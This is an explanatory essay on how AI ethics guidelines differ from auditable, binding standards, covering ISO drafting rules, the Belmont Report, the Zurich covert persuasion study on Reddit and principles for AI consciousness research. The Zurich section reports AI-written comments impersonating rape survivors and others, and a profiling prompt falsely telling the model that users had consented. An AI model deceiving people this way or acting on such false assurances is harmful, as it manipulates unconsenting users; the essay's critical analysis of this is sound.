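# Ethical guidelines for AI experiments and auditable standards: how they differ and what enforcement each needs

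## What makes a rule auditable and what makes it binding

People who run experiments with artificial intelligence work under company principles, professional codes, technical standards and laws. Some of these texts state values and rely on the reader's good faith. Others state requirements that an outsider can check against records, and some of those carry penalties. When an experiment goes wrong, these differences determine whether anyone can establish that the experimenter broke a rule, and whether breaking it has consequences.

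The term "AI experiment" covers three activities here. Researchers use AI on people, for example when a university team posts AI-written arguments in an online forum to test whether they change readers' minds. Developers also test their own systems. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had "red-teamers" attack to find its weaknesses. And some researchers study AI systems that might have moral status, meaning that their own interests matter morally. In such an experiment, researchers might offer a language model points in a game, attach a penalty that the instructions describe as painful, and record how many points the model gives up to avoid it.

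### Guidelines, standards and audits

An ethical guideline describes how people ought to act and leaves them to interpret and apply it. An auditable standard is a set of requirements specific enough for an independent person to decide from evidence whether an organisation meets each one.

A document called a standard may contain only guidelines, so one has to read its sentences to find out whether it is auditable. The joint drafting rules of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard as a document that a recognised body has approved by consensus and that provides "rules, guidelines or characteristics" for repeated use (ISO/IEC, 2021). For example, ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) is an International Standard that consists of advice.

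Standards bodies make that easier by giving each modal verb a fixed meaning. Under the drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement, and "should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the drafters think particularly suitable without excluding others. "May" gives permission, and "can" states a possibility. "Must" is only for constraints from outside the document, such as legislation or a law of nature. An organisation that wants to claim conformity can therefore identify exactly which sentences it has to satisfy. When a corporate AI charter mixes "we will", "we strive to" and "teams should", readers cannot tell from the verbs which statements are requirements.

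A rule needs more than the word "shall" to be auditable. ISO/IEC define a requirement by its "objectively verifiable criteria" and forbid phrases such as "sufficiently strong", because two competent people can disagree about what is sufficient. Drafters may specify a product's reliability or lifetime only if a known test can check the claim in a reasonably short time, and a manufacturer's guarantee cannot replace that test. "The AI system shall remain safe throughout its use" would fail both rules, because it gives no criteria for "safe" and no known short test can check safety over the system's whole period of use.

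An audit checks conduct against such criteria. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit*, a glossary entry that reproduces ISO's definition, describes a systematic, independent and documented process in which the auditor obtains objective evidence and evaluates it to determine how far the audited party fulfils the audit criteria. The agency's *Audit evidence* defines evidence as records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the criteria and verifiable.

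The definition's independence condition excludes people who are responsible for the thing under audit, but not their colleagues. An internal audit, by or on behalf of the organisation itself, therefore counts as an audit, as does an audit by a customer of its supplier, or by a certification body or regulator. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that outside parties tend not to see internal AI audits as credible, partly because companies rarely publish the results. Manheim and colleagues argue that internal auditing easily turns into "safety-washing", and that external audits are better, but only if the auditors have credible standards to apply.

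Certification is a written statement by an outside body that an organisation meets a standard. Accreditation is formal recognition that the certifying or auditing body is competent and impartial. ISO uses the general term "conformity assessment" for demonstrating that a product, process, system, person or body meets specified requirements.

None of these terms implies a penalty. A rule is binding when someone else can impose a consequence on whoever breaks it, such as a fine, a lost licence, a cancelled contract or the withdrawal of research funds. Enforcement is the use of that power, and a binding rule can go unenforced for years.

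### Four tests of auditability

The definitions suggest four things to look for in any sentence of a rulebook.

1. **A named responsible party.** Somebody has to be the one who complied or failed to. This is harder in AI than in most fields: Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, points out that large teams build these systems and that people can rarely trace a problem to a single member or action. A rule can assign responsibility in advance, even where nobody could reconstruct it afterwards.

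2. **An observable act or state.** An auditor can see whether a researcher obtained a signature or disconnected a machine. Whether the researcher "took ethics seriously" is not something an auditor can see.

3. **A threshold or decision rule.** The text has to fix the point at which compliance ends. The threshold may be a number, a yes-or-no condition or a procedure such as a committee vote, provided that two auditors with the same evidence would reach the same finding.

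4. **A record that survives the event.** Many AI tests run in temporary computing environments that operators delete afterwards. If the logs go too, a perfectly worded rule has nothing to meet. Verma and colleagues treat auditability for this reason as a property of the AI system and the organisation around it, one that depends on documentation, traceable data and access to logs. They separate it from explainability: an auditor may be able to check a system against a standard even if nobody can explain how the system reaches its outputs.

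These tests apply to sentences. A single document can pass on page four and fail on page five, and many do.

Ethical principles are not auditable until someone decides what failing them would look like in a particular product. ISO's auditing guidelines accept an organisation's own policies as audit criteria, and *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes using AI principles in the same way. Where no formal standard exists, internal auditors would take the company's declared principles and, before a product is released, analyse how it could fail to achieve them. The proposal is sensible, but it requires the auditors to write the criteria they then apply. Two auditors could define failing at "fairness" differently without either making a mistake.

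### One guideline rewritten as requirements

Almost any code of conduct could include the sentence "Researchers should avoid harming third parties when testing AI agents." An AI agent is a system that acts through software tools, for instance by browsing websites, running code or sending messages. A third party is anyone outside the test who has not agreed to take part.

The sentence fails all four tests. "Researchers" could mean the person running the experiment, the head of the laboratory or the company. "Avoid" describes an effort. "Harming" has no threshold, so it might cover both a crashed hospital server and a mildly confusing email, or only the server. No one is required to keep a record. "Should" also makes the sentence a recommendation. An auditable version might read as follows.

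1. Before each test of an AI agent, the organisation shall enter the test in a register and name one employee as test lead.
2. The test lead shall list every computer system that the agent may contact. The list shall contain only systems that the organisation owns or whose owner has given dated, written permission.
3. The test lead shall block all other network traffic, and shall not start the test until a trial connection to an unlisted address has failed.
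4. If the agent reaches an unlisted system, the test lead shall stop the test within five minutes and notify the system's owner within 24 hours.
5. The organisation shall keep the list, the permissions, the result of the trial connection and a full log of the agent's actions for three years, in storage that neither the agent nor the test lead can alter.

The figures are placeholders, and a drafting committee would have to justify its own, but an auditor who has never met the test lead could now carry out the audit. The auditor would draw a sample of tests from the register, match each listed system to a permission, compare the network log with the list and check the time stamps. The auditor should also compare the register with the bills for computing time, since an unregistered test would leave no other trace in these records.

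Requirement 3 follows another drafting convention, the ISO/IEC preference for performance requirements over design requirements. A standard for tables, for example, should state the load a table has to withstand rather than prescribe four wooden legs. Requirement 3 likewise lets the test lead choose the firewall and requires only that the trial connection fail. ISO/IEC acknowledge in their drafting rules that performance requirements can lead to long and costly testing.

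The rewriting also loses much of the original meaning by replacing "harm" with a boundary around a network. An agent could use an approved email server to send a stranger a convincing threat, and the organisation would still have met all five requirements. Another agent could breach the rules without hurting anyone by fetching the time from a public clock server that someone forgot to list. A test lead who cares only about passing the audit has no reason to think about the threatened stranger. In the research that Mittelstadt reviews, professionals often do treat rules this way, following codes of ethics in letter rather than spirit, or as a checklist.

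The requirements also contain hidden moral decisions. Requirement 2 treats the permission of a system's owner as sufficient, so if the system holds the records of ten thousand customers, whoever wrote the requirement decided that the customers need not be asked. Almost everyone agrees that researchers should not harm bystanders, but by Mittelstadt's general argument, that agreement does not extend to the particular rules a committee derives from it, and each step of the derivation needs its own justification.

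Specific rules also go out of date. Manheim and colleagues recall that people at first assumed that models which only produce text could not carry out multi-stage projects. AutoGPT, a program that used several instances of a language model to pursue multi-step plans, ended that assumption in early 2023. No internal audit of the underlying model had tested for the risk, because until then it was speculative. The five requirements above have a similar gap, since they are written for agents that reach third parties over a network. They would not help if the agent were controlling a robot in a corridor, whereas the original guideline, though vague, would still apply.

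Drafters can recover part of the loss. They can keep the old sentence as a recommendation beside the requirements and add a sixth requirement that, before each test, the test lead must write down how it could foreseeably harm outsiders and the reasons for going ahead. An auditor can then check that the assessment exists, that it is dated before the test, and that it wasn't copied from other files. To judge whether the reasoning is good, the auditor would have to become a reviewer. At research institutions, an ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, does this by reviewing research before it starts.

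### Auditable and binding are separate properties

From what has been described so far, the organisation in the example could ignore all six requirements without consequence. ISO/IEC state that a standard does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it, although a law or contract that refers to it can. ISO also tells its drafters that its standards are voluntary and not on the same level as law. Whether a rule is binding does not depend on how precisely it is worded, so precise and vague rules each occur in both binding and voluntary forms.

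| | Binding | Not binding |
|---|---|---|
| Auditable | US rules for making medicines, which government inspectors check | ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI that organisations adopt by choice |
| Not auditable | A doctor's duty to act in the patient's best interests, on pain of losing the licence to practise | A company's published AI principles |

The doctor's duty shows that a rule can be enforced without auditable wording. "Best interests" has no threshold that an inspector could check, so a medical board or a court hears evidence about one patient and judges the doctor's conduct against what the profession regards as competent care. This usually happens after the damage is done. It works tolerably well where the adjudicator has authority and the profession has a developed idea of good practice, but AI development has so far lacked both. Mittelstadt notes that the two large professional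 associations in computing, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), can do little more to a member than expel them, and that an expelled engineer can go on working because in most countries the job needs no licence.

The boundary between the columns is less firm than it looks in the table. A company that never seeks a certificate under a voluntary standard risks nothing by ignoring it. Once the company is certified, the certifying body can withdraw the certificate, and losing it may hurt more than a small fine if a large customer requires it. Whether a rule binds a company therefore depends on what the company has opted into, and this can change from one year to the next without any change to the rule's text.

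Around 2020 most AI guidelines belonged in the bottom right cell. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, began an inventory of them in 2019. Its early evaluation, *Ethical AI guidelines*, covered 21 voluntary commitments, quality seals and similar schemes and found that only three mentioned any oversight or quality control. By April 2020 the inventory held more than 160 documents, and *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) reported that only ten of them, about 6 percent, had practical enforcement mechanisms. Companies mostly made voluntary commitments, and state bodies mostly made recommendations to public administrations.

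The count of ten binding guidelines rests on a fairly generous definition. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020), which gives the total as 173, classed a guideline as binding if the organisation behind it could sanction a breach. That included organisations that could revoke certificates they had issued, and companies with an ethics board or ombudsperson whose powers might be limited to questioning a decision. The number could be smaller if a binding guideline had to let someone outside the company impose a consequence. The inventory deliberately excluded legislation, so the figure never covered all the rules that AI developers faced. AlgorithmWatch stopped accepting submissions in April 2024, and the count is now a historical record of the years before the main AI laws.

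No later study repeats that count. The closest is *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026), which examines a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In July 2025 the catalogue held 938 tools, of which 24 were trust or quality marks, schemes that label a system or organisation as meeting certain criteria. Because these are tools rather than guidelines, comparing 24 in 938 with the earlier ten in 160 would not show a trend. Papademas and colleagues found that the marks concentrate on checking and monitoring systems that developers have already built, and give much less attention to planning and data collection, which is when an experimenter decides who might be exposed to risk.

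### Whether principles are worth having without enforcement

Mittelstadt made the best-known case that principles alone cannot secure good conduct. By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and reviewers had noticed that many of them were close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. A European Commission expert group, for example, proposed respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Mittelstadt argued that principles had earned their respectable record in medicine because of supporting conditions, all of which AI development lacked, so the similarity was less of a sign of progress than it seemed.

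He names four differences. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a legal duty of loyalty, whereas developers in private companies owe that duty to shareholders. Doctors have also argued for centuries about what a good doctor does, and have revised their standards after scandals in medicine. Medicine has tested ways of turning principles into daily practice, such as ethics committees, licensing and case precedents, and it has sanctions. Without these, words like "fairness" conceal disagreement. Two companies can sign the same statement, mean incompatible things by it and never find out, because neither has to show anyone how it applies the statement. A company gives up nothing by signing and may improve its reputation. Signing may also give legislators a reason to hold off on regulation.

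The empirical support for this is reasonable but indirect, because none of the research cited here measured how people behave when they run AI experiments. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the ACM's code of ethics had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. He also cites a meta-analysis of research on professional codes, which found that a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations embedded it in their culture and actively enforced it. Hagendorff reviews 22 major AI guidelines and concludes that they mostly do not influence decisions in the field.

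Part of Mittelstadt's argument is also out of date. He wrote in 2019 that no unified legal framework for AI existed, but the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, now provides one for a large market. His point about aims has held up better, because a company that tests its own product still has no equivalent of the patient, whose interests medicine is meant to serve.

Anaïs Rességuier and Rowena Rodrigues are often cited on the same side, for a 2020 article on the toothlessness of AI ethics, but their position is more awkward for both camps. According to a summary by Segerdahl, an ethicist at Uppsala University, on the university's Ethics Blog, they share the worry that companies use declarations of principle to escape regulation. However, they object mainly to treating ethics as a softer kind of law. This turns ethics into a list of provisions, which is of little use when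 a technology keeps producing situations that nobody imagined when the list was written. They want ethics to be a repeated effort to see what is new in a situation. On this view, more precise provisions might make good law but would not repair AI ethics.

This is the strongest argument for guidelines, and the rewritten clause supports it. The five requirements did not protect the stranger who received a threat through an approved server. A test lead who had taken the original sentence seriously might have noticed the danger. People who accept the purpose of a rule are also more likely to apply it sensibly and less likely to look for the easiest way to pass. Mittelstadt would agree with most of this. He calls ethics a process, warns against reducing it to technical fixes and expects principled disagreement to continue. He also asks for binding accountability structures, independent ethical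 audits and, for high-risk systems, licences for developers.

AlgorithmWatch's compilers harshly criticised most of the documents they collected, but they thought that guidelines shape what researchers work on and what companies feel obliged to discuss. For example, organisations had begun to mention algorithmic bias almost by default when they introduced an AI system. This is little evidence of what they do about bias, but a topic is unlikely to become a requirement if nobody discusses it.

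The defence of guidelines is weakest on the question of who judges. An experimenter following a guideline has to notice a risk, weigh it fairly and perhaps abandon a test that a team has spent months preparing. Judgement is most needed when the answer is inconvenient, and an unenforced guideline leaves it to the person with the most to lose from that answer. The meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites is consistent with this, since codes made a difference where someone enforced them. A principle can be enforced without becoming a checklist. An ethics committee can apply a vague principle to a new case and refuse permission, much as a medical board applies "best interests". The principle stays flexible, and someone with less at stake makes the decision.

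## Experiments on people: the Belmont Report and the Zurich study on Reddit

An ethics committee can block a study only if someone has given it that power. In the United States, the power comes largely from federal funding, because a university that wants government money for research on people must let a committee review it first. A national commission that Congress created in 1974 set out the principles behind this system in a short text, *The Belmont Report* (1979).

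### From three principles to a condition of funding

Congress acted after a series of scandals, most famously the Tuskegee syphilis study. For four decades the US Public Health Service observed the disease in poor, rural Black men. It withheld effective treatment long after other patients could get it, to avoid interrupting the study. The commission responded with three principles. Respect for persons requires researchers to let people decide for themselves whether to take part, and to protect those who cannot. Beneficence requires them to avoid harm, maximize possible benefits and minimize possible harms. Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gains from it.

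The commissioners derived informed consent from respect for persons, the assessment of risks and benefits from beneficence, and the fair selection of subjects from justice. They warned that the principles would not settle every case beyond dispute. They were more definite about experiments that hide something from their subjects, which they accepted only on three conditions:

1. The secrecy is truly necessary for the research, and not merely convenient for the researcher.
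2. The undisclosed risks are no more than minimal.
3. The researchers have an adequate plan for debriefing the subjects, where appropriate, and for telling them the results.

According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal regulation called the Common Rule codified the Belmont principles in 1991. Many federal departments and agencies have adopted it, and they revised it in 2017. But the federal health department had already issued guidelines in 1971 and made them regulations in 1974, so the Belmont commission was partly supplying reasons for an existing system.

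Most duties under the Common Rule leave evidence. An institution first gives the government a written assurance that it will comply. A review board then examines each study before it starts, unless the study falls into an exempt category. The board has at least five members, including one non-scientist and one person with no other tie to the institution. It can approve the study, demand changes or reject it, and the institution's managers cannot overrule a rejection. Researchers must obtain informed consent, although the board may waive this for a minimal-risk study that could not practicably go ahead otherwise. They also need the board's agreement before changing the approved plan, except to remove an immediate hazard. The institution keeps the proposals, minutes and votes for at least three years.

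Most of these duties can be audited. Whether a study poses only "minimal risk" is still a matter of opinion, but the board decides it by vote, and an auditor can check whether the researchers waited for that vote.

The penalties can affect research far beyond the study at fault. A board can suspend a study, and a funding agency can end its support. The federal Office for Human Research Protections can also suspend an institution's assurance, which halts its federally funded research on people. In July 2001, the office did this to Johns Hopkins University, stopping nearly all such research at its medical institutions. Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, had died the month before, after inhaling the drug hexamethonium in an asthma study. The office found that the researchers and the board had missed published evidence linking the drug to lung damage, and that the board did not discuss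 most proposals individually at its meetings. Within a week it let work resume under a corrective plan, but many unrelated studies had to go through review again. A university that could face this has a strong reason to make its researchers follow procedure, but the board's approval of the asthma study did not prevent Roche's death.

### Where the Common Rule stops

The rule does not bind companies that pay for their own research. Kristen Greene, a social scientist at NIST, calls ethical review "a choice" for the private sector. Drug companies are an exception, because the Food and Drug Administration has its own rules on consent and review.

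The best-known example of the gap is a Facebook experiment. For one week in January 2012, the company altered the news feeds of 689,003 users, showing some of them fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, to test whether the tone of their own posts would change. The tone changed very slightly. When a Facebook researcher and two academics published the result in 2014, many users were angry that nobody had asked their permission. The review board at Cornell University, where one of the academics worked, had decided that the study did not need its review because Facebook had run the experiment and the university's researchers had worked only with the results. The journal's editor published a note of concern but acknowledged that a private company had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

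Cornell's reasoning depended on another limit, the treatment of existing data. *Looking before we leap* (2022), a study of research ethics committees by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, notes that many guidelines exempt work on public or repurposed datasets. Such work makes up a large part of AI research. Few researchers who study Reddit posts seem to consult a committee. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 finding that only 13.9 percent of such studies mentioned a term like "institutional review board".

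Reporting is also poor where AI researchers deal with people directly. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to go through the papers of two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, from 2021 to 2023. About 9 percent of the papers collected new data from people. Of these, 26 percent reported an independent ethics review and 17.5 percent reported consent. Some teams may have obtained review or consent without reporting it, so the actual rates may be higher. At NeurIPS, 54 percent of the relevant papers reported a review, compared with 10 percent at AAAI. NeurIPS has asked authors about review-board approval in a submission checklist since 2021, which may explain part of the difference.

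### The Zurich experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment between November 2024 and March 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous draft, criticized earlier persuasion studies for using artificial settings, often with paid participants who knew they were being observed. The researchers wanted to see how AI performed in ordinary debate, and they did not tell the users, the moderators, or Reddit about the experiment.

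Their system removed posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then assigned the rest at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, language models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. For the "community aligned" condition, the team further trained a model on comments that had earned deltas in the past. The system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and a language model chose the winner in a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account then posted it, usually after about 15 minutes. According to the draft, a researcher read every comment to make sure it was not harmful or unethical.

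Counts of the comments differ. The team's draft, written before the experiment ended, mentions 1,061 posts. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed a public archive of 1,532 comments, and 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported more than 1,700.

In the draft, personalised replies earned a delta 18 percent of the time, generic replies 17 percent and community-aligned replies 9 percent, against 3 percent for human comments. The comparison with humans is weakened because the team randomised posts among three kinds of AI reply, but not between AI and human authors. It therefore compared the best of 16 drafts on selected posts with whatever people happened to write. It also discarded posts that later disappeared, which left 478. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study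 after backlash* gives a total of 137 deltas, or about 9 percent of the archived comments, which is still roughly three times the human rate. The personal profiles made no detectable difference, since the confidence intervals for personalised replies (13 to 25 percent) and generic replies (12 to 23 percent) overlap almost entirely.

Many of the comments were also untrue. Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model label the archive and found that 43 percent of comments adopted a first-person identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a past experience. One account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a third as a worker at a domestic violence shelter. If a researcher did read every comment beforehand, that researcher evidently did not count a false claim to have survived rape as "harmful". The team also wrote in the profiling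 model's instructions that the users had given informed consent and that the model need not worry about ethics.

### What the committee advised and what followed

The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and said that the university's review board had approved the study. However, a university spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025) that in 2024 the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had reviewed a project on AI and political polarisation, and that one of its four studies concerned chatbots in online forums. In a statement in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university said that the committee had considered the study "exceptionally challenging". The committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants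 as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

The university added that the committee's assessments are recommendations "that are not legally binding". Swiss law requires prior approval for research on human disease and the human body, but not for a study of online debate. The researchers were therefore able to ignore the committee's advice. If they had followed it, they could not have run the experiment secretly, because the forum does not allow undisclosed AI comments.

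They also changed the design. In their public notice, *META*, the moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) report that the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without consulting it. The researchers had used a group application, a procedure for projects in which the details of each study are still open.

The moderators complained to the university. The committee's chair replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning but the committee had no legal authority to prevent publication. The university also thought suppressing the paper would be disproportionate, because it considered the insights important and the risks minimal. On 26 April the moderators told the forum's users. Reddit had already removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms, apparently without realising what they were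 for, and it now banned the rest. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the team. Within days the university said the researchers had decided of their own accord not to publish. It also said it would investigate, and that the committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

Reddit's rules thus had a clearer consequence than the committee's advice, though losing an account does little harm to a research team that already has its data. Public anger probably did more than either to keep the paper out of a journal, because the university had defended publication until the story became public.

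### Whether the experiment had to be secret

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but stood by their decision. They argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that the subject mattered to society, and that users of this forum ask for arguments against their own views. The Belmont conditions for withholding information from subjects are a fair test of this defence, although they did not bind a Swiss team and the commission expressly declined to set policy on "social experimentation".

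The researchers' argument from necessity has some merit, but other teams have studied AI persuasion with consent. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes three large survey experiments with informed consent and reviews by two university committees and a board at the UK AI Security Institute. The Zurich team would answer that people in a survey know they are in one. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) used a setting closer to everyday life in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbots quietly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, but they did not know what the chatbot was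 trying to do.

This hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues list the participants' awareness as a limitation, and talking to a chatbot differs from talking to a stranger in a forum, so their experiment does not replace the one in Zurich. But it shows that researchers can ask people whether they want to take part and still conceal the part that matters for the result. It also had a randomised control group and measured attitudes directly, so its results are easier to interpret than a count of deltas.

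The university called the risks minimal, but Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, wrote that manipulating people by deception and without consent "is not 'low risk'". Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes her and Sara Gilbert of Cornell, who feared that forum members might stop debating if they could not trust that they were talking to people. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a member of Switzerland's national advisory commission on biomedical ethics, said that researchers have to inform participants even about low risks.

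The debriefing was clearly inadequate. The researchers informed the moderators and left it to them to tell everyone else. Someone who changed their mind because of an invented survivor's testimony would have had to find the moderators' notice and recognise the account's name to learn that the testimony was fake. By contrast, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that every participant whom the AI had tried to persuade of a conspiracy theory received a corrective debriefing before leaving.

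### Reviewing plans and checking conduct

Binding advice would probably have stopped the original plan, but not the personal profiling that the team adopted after the review. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that committees traditionally review a project once, before it begins, while many risks of AI research appear later. American boards have somewhat more power, because changes need their approval and they may send someone to observe the research. But they rarely have the staff to observe, and the 2017 revision ended yearly re-review for most minimal-risk studies. Government inspectors visit laboratories that experiment on animals, but an online experiment can run for months without anyone outside the team looking at it.

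Checking the Zurich study would not have been difficult or required any expertise in AI. If 43 percent of the comments contained an invented identity, a random sample of ten comments had a better than 99 percent chance of including at least one. A reviewer who also read the instructions to the profiling model would have found the false statement about consent.

Still, only prior review can prevent the harm. The warning, the bans and the withdrawn paper all came after the team had deceived hundreds of people. The committee, working only from a plan, had already identified the weak justification, the lack of information for participants and the conflict with Reddit's rules, but it lacked the power to insist on changes. Prior review also produces a document that others can later compare with what the researchers did. The moderators could object to an unapproved change of design only because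 a committee had approved an earlier one.

The faculty's committee has since put part of this in writing in the University of Zurich's *Wegleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), its guide for applicants. The committee registers group applications on the condition that no later change turns a "no" on the risk checklist into a "yes". It also refuses to register studies that have already begun. A yes-or-no checklist gives an auditor a definite criterion, but it would reveal a change like the one in 2024–25 only if somebody compared the finished study with the form.

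### Proposals to widen review

Several groups want ethics review to cover more AI research, but they differ on how strongly to require it. Greene and four colleagues at NIST proposed in 2024 that everyone who does research involving people, including companies, should apply the Belmont principles, and that the principles should also protect people whose data train AI systems. "We're not advocating more government regulation," Greene said. Their proposal would therefore leave companies free to decline, as they are now. McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, adds accountability to the Belmont principles because companies have so much more money and legal knowledge than the people they study.

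Linnet Taylor goes further, arguing in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* that technology companies constantly experiment on the public by releasing unfinished products and observing how people use them, and that regulators should widen the definition of an experiment to include this. The wider definition would close the gap that the Facebook study exposed. It would also classify almost every software update as an experiment, so a regulator would need a threshold for which updates count, and Taylor does not offer one. The European Union's AI Act is narrower and sets consent rules for certain tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions.

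The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that committees review high-risk projects at several stages, for instance when researchers collect data and again before they publish. It also calls for a new set of principles, "Belmont 2.0", and for impact statements in which researchers describe the wider effects of their work on society. Multi-stage review addresses the main weakness in the Zurich case. Impact statements fit less easily into the American system, because under the Common Rule boards should not count the long-range effects of applying new knowledge among the risks of a study. Their quality is also hard to audit. The institute suggests that funders make such statements a condition of grants, the same method that gave the Belmont principles their force.

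More review adds work for committees, many of which already rely on unpaid members with little training in AI. At a workshop that the University of Oxford held in March 2024 to revise its own procedures, participants preferred to keep the existing committees and add a panel of AI experts and periodic reviews. Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues (2025) report in *Ethics Review of AI research* that some participants feared committees would treat a harmless project strictly just because it uses AI. They wanted the level of scrutiny to depend on the risk to people.

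For experiments in online communities, Jaidka and Ahmed suggest consulting the community, disclosing AI authorship and prohibiting AI systems from impersonating people. The r/changemyview moderators asked the University of Zurich for a stricter rule: explicit permission from a platform's moderators before any study that interacts with users. An auditor could easily check for that permission, but the rule would also let moderators veto research that might embarrass them, such as a test of whether they remove racist abuse. A committee could keep the power to override a refusal if it had to record its reasons before the study began.

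## Experiments on AI systems that might be conscious

The users of r/changemyview complained once they learned they had been experimented on, and the university and Reddit had to respond. If an AI system can suffer in an experiment, nobody can rely on it to complain. Training shapes what a language model writes about itself, so neither a complaint nor the lack of one proves much about whether it is suffering. Researchers also disagree about whether any current AI system is conscious, meaning that it has experiences such as pain. Rules for these experiments therefore have to work without reliable complaints and without agreement that the system can be harmed.

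*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), by Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas, is a voluntary guideline. Butlin, a philosopher, was then at the University of Oxford, and the London research company Conscium funded his work on the paper. Lappas works for Conscium and teaches at the Athens University of Economics and Business.

### Five voluntary principles

Butlin and Lappas think developers may be able to build conscious AI now or in the near future. Because software is easy to copy, a mistake could create very large numbers of suffering systems. A company might also make a conscious system by accident, so Butlin and Lappas want even companies with no interest in consciousness to have a policy. They propose five principles.

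1. **Objectives.** Organisations should prioritise research on understanding and assessing AI consciousness. The aims are to prevent mistreatment and suffering and to learn what benefits and risks conscious systems would bring.
2. **Development.** They should try to build conscious systems only if this would contribute significantly to those aims, and only with effective ways to minimise the suffering that the systems experience or cause.
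3. **Phased approach.** They should move gradually towards systems that are more likely to be conscious or to have richer experiences. On the way they should follow strict, transparent safety protocols and consult outside experts on whether to continue, so that they can stop before the stakes are high.
4. **Knowledge sharing.** They should make their findings available to the public, other researchers and the authorities, but hold back information that would help irresponsible people create conscious systems and mistreat them.
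5. **Communication.** They should avoid overconfident or misleading statements about their ability to understand or create conscious AI. Public error is costly in both directions: people could neglect systems that suffer, or spend political effort on the welfare of systems that feel nothing.

An open letter supporting the principles had more than 100 signatories, according to the Taipei Times (2025). They included the actor and writer Stephen Fry, the computer scientist Anthony Finkelstein, and staff at Amazon and the advertising group WPP. An Amazon employee's signature does not commit Amazon to the principles. Macao News reports that Conscium organised both the letter and the paper, that WPP partly funds Conscium, and that WPP's chief AI officer co-founded it.

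Butlin and Lappas ask organisations to commit publicly to their principles, but they do not expect this to be enough and think legislation will probably be necessary. They also suggest that funders could require researchers to follow the principles, as happened with the Belmont principles. At least one organisation, PRISM, has adopted them. PRISM's *Confronting a Future with Conscious Machines* describes a workshop it held where participants broadly welcomed Butlin and Lappas's principles, though one wanted more about the processes for accountability.

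### What an auditor could check

Every principle uses the word "should", so all five are recommendations under the ISO/IEC drafting convention. They do identify the organisation as the responsible party. They differ more in whether they specify an observable act, set a threshold and leave a lasting record.

The principle on objectives uses the word "prioritise" without setting a threshold. An auditor could count the people and money devoted to consciousness research but would have no required figure to compare them with. A laboratory with one welfare researcher and a thousand engineers could claim to comply.

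The development principle is even harder to audit, because it applies to organisations that pursue conscious AI, and a company can deny doing so. It also requires "effective" protection against suffering, which nobody can demonstrate without a way to tell whether the system is suffering.

A phased approach comes closest to an auditable requirement. A laboratory can write down its stages, name the outside experts and keep dated minutes of each decision to proceed. Butlin and Lappas also ask for independent audits. Ordering the stages is difficult because someone has to judge which systems are "more likely to be conscious". A laboratory could settle this in advance by listing technical features that would trigger a review. In 2023, Butlin helped draw up a list of such features based on scientific theories of consciousness. One theory links consciousness to a "global workspace", a shared channel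 of limited capacity that broadcasts information to many specialised processes. An engineer can check whether a system has such a component without believing the theory.

An auditor can confirm that an organisation has a knowledge-sharing protocol and compare it with what the organisation has published. But the organisation could use the exception for dangerous information to justify withholding almost any result, unless it also logs each result it withholds and shows the log to a confidential reviewer.

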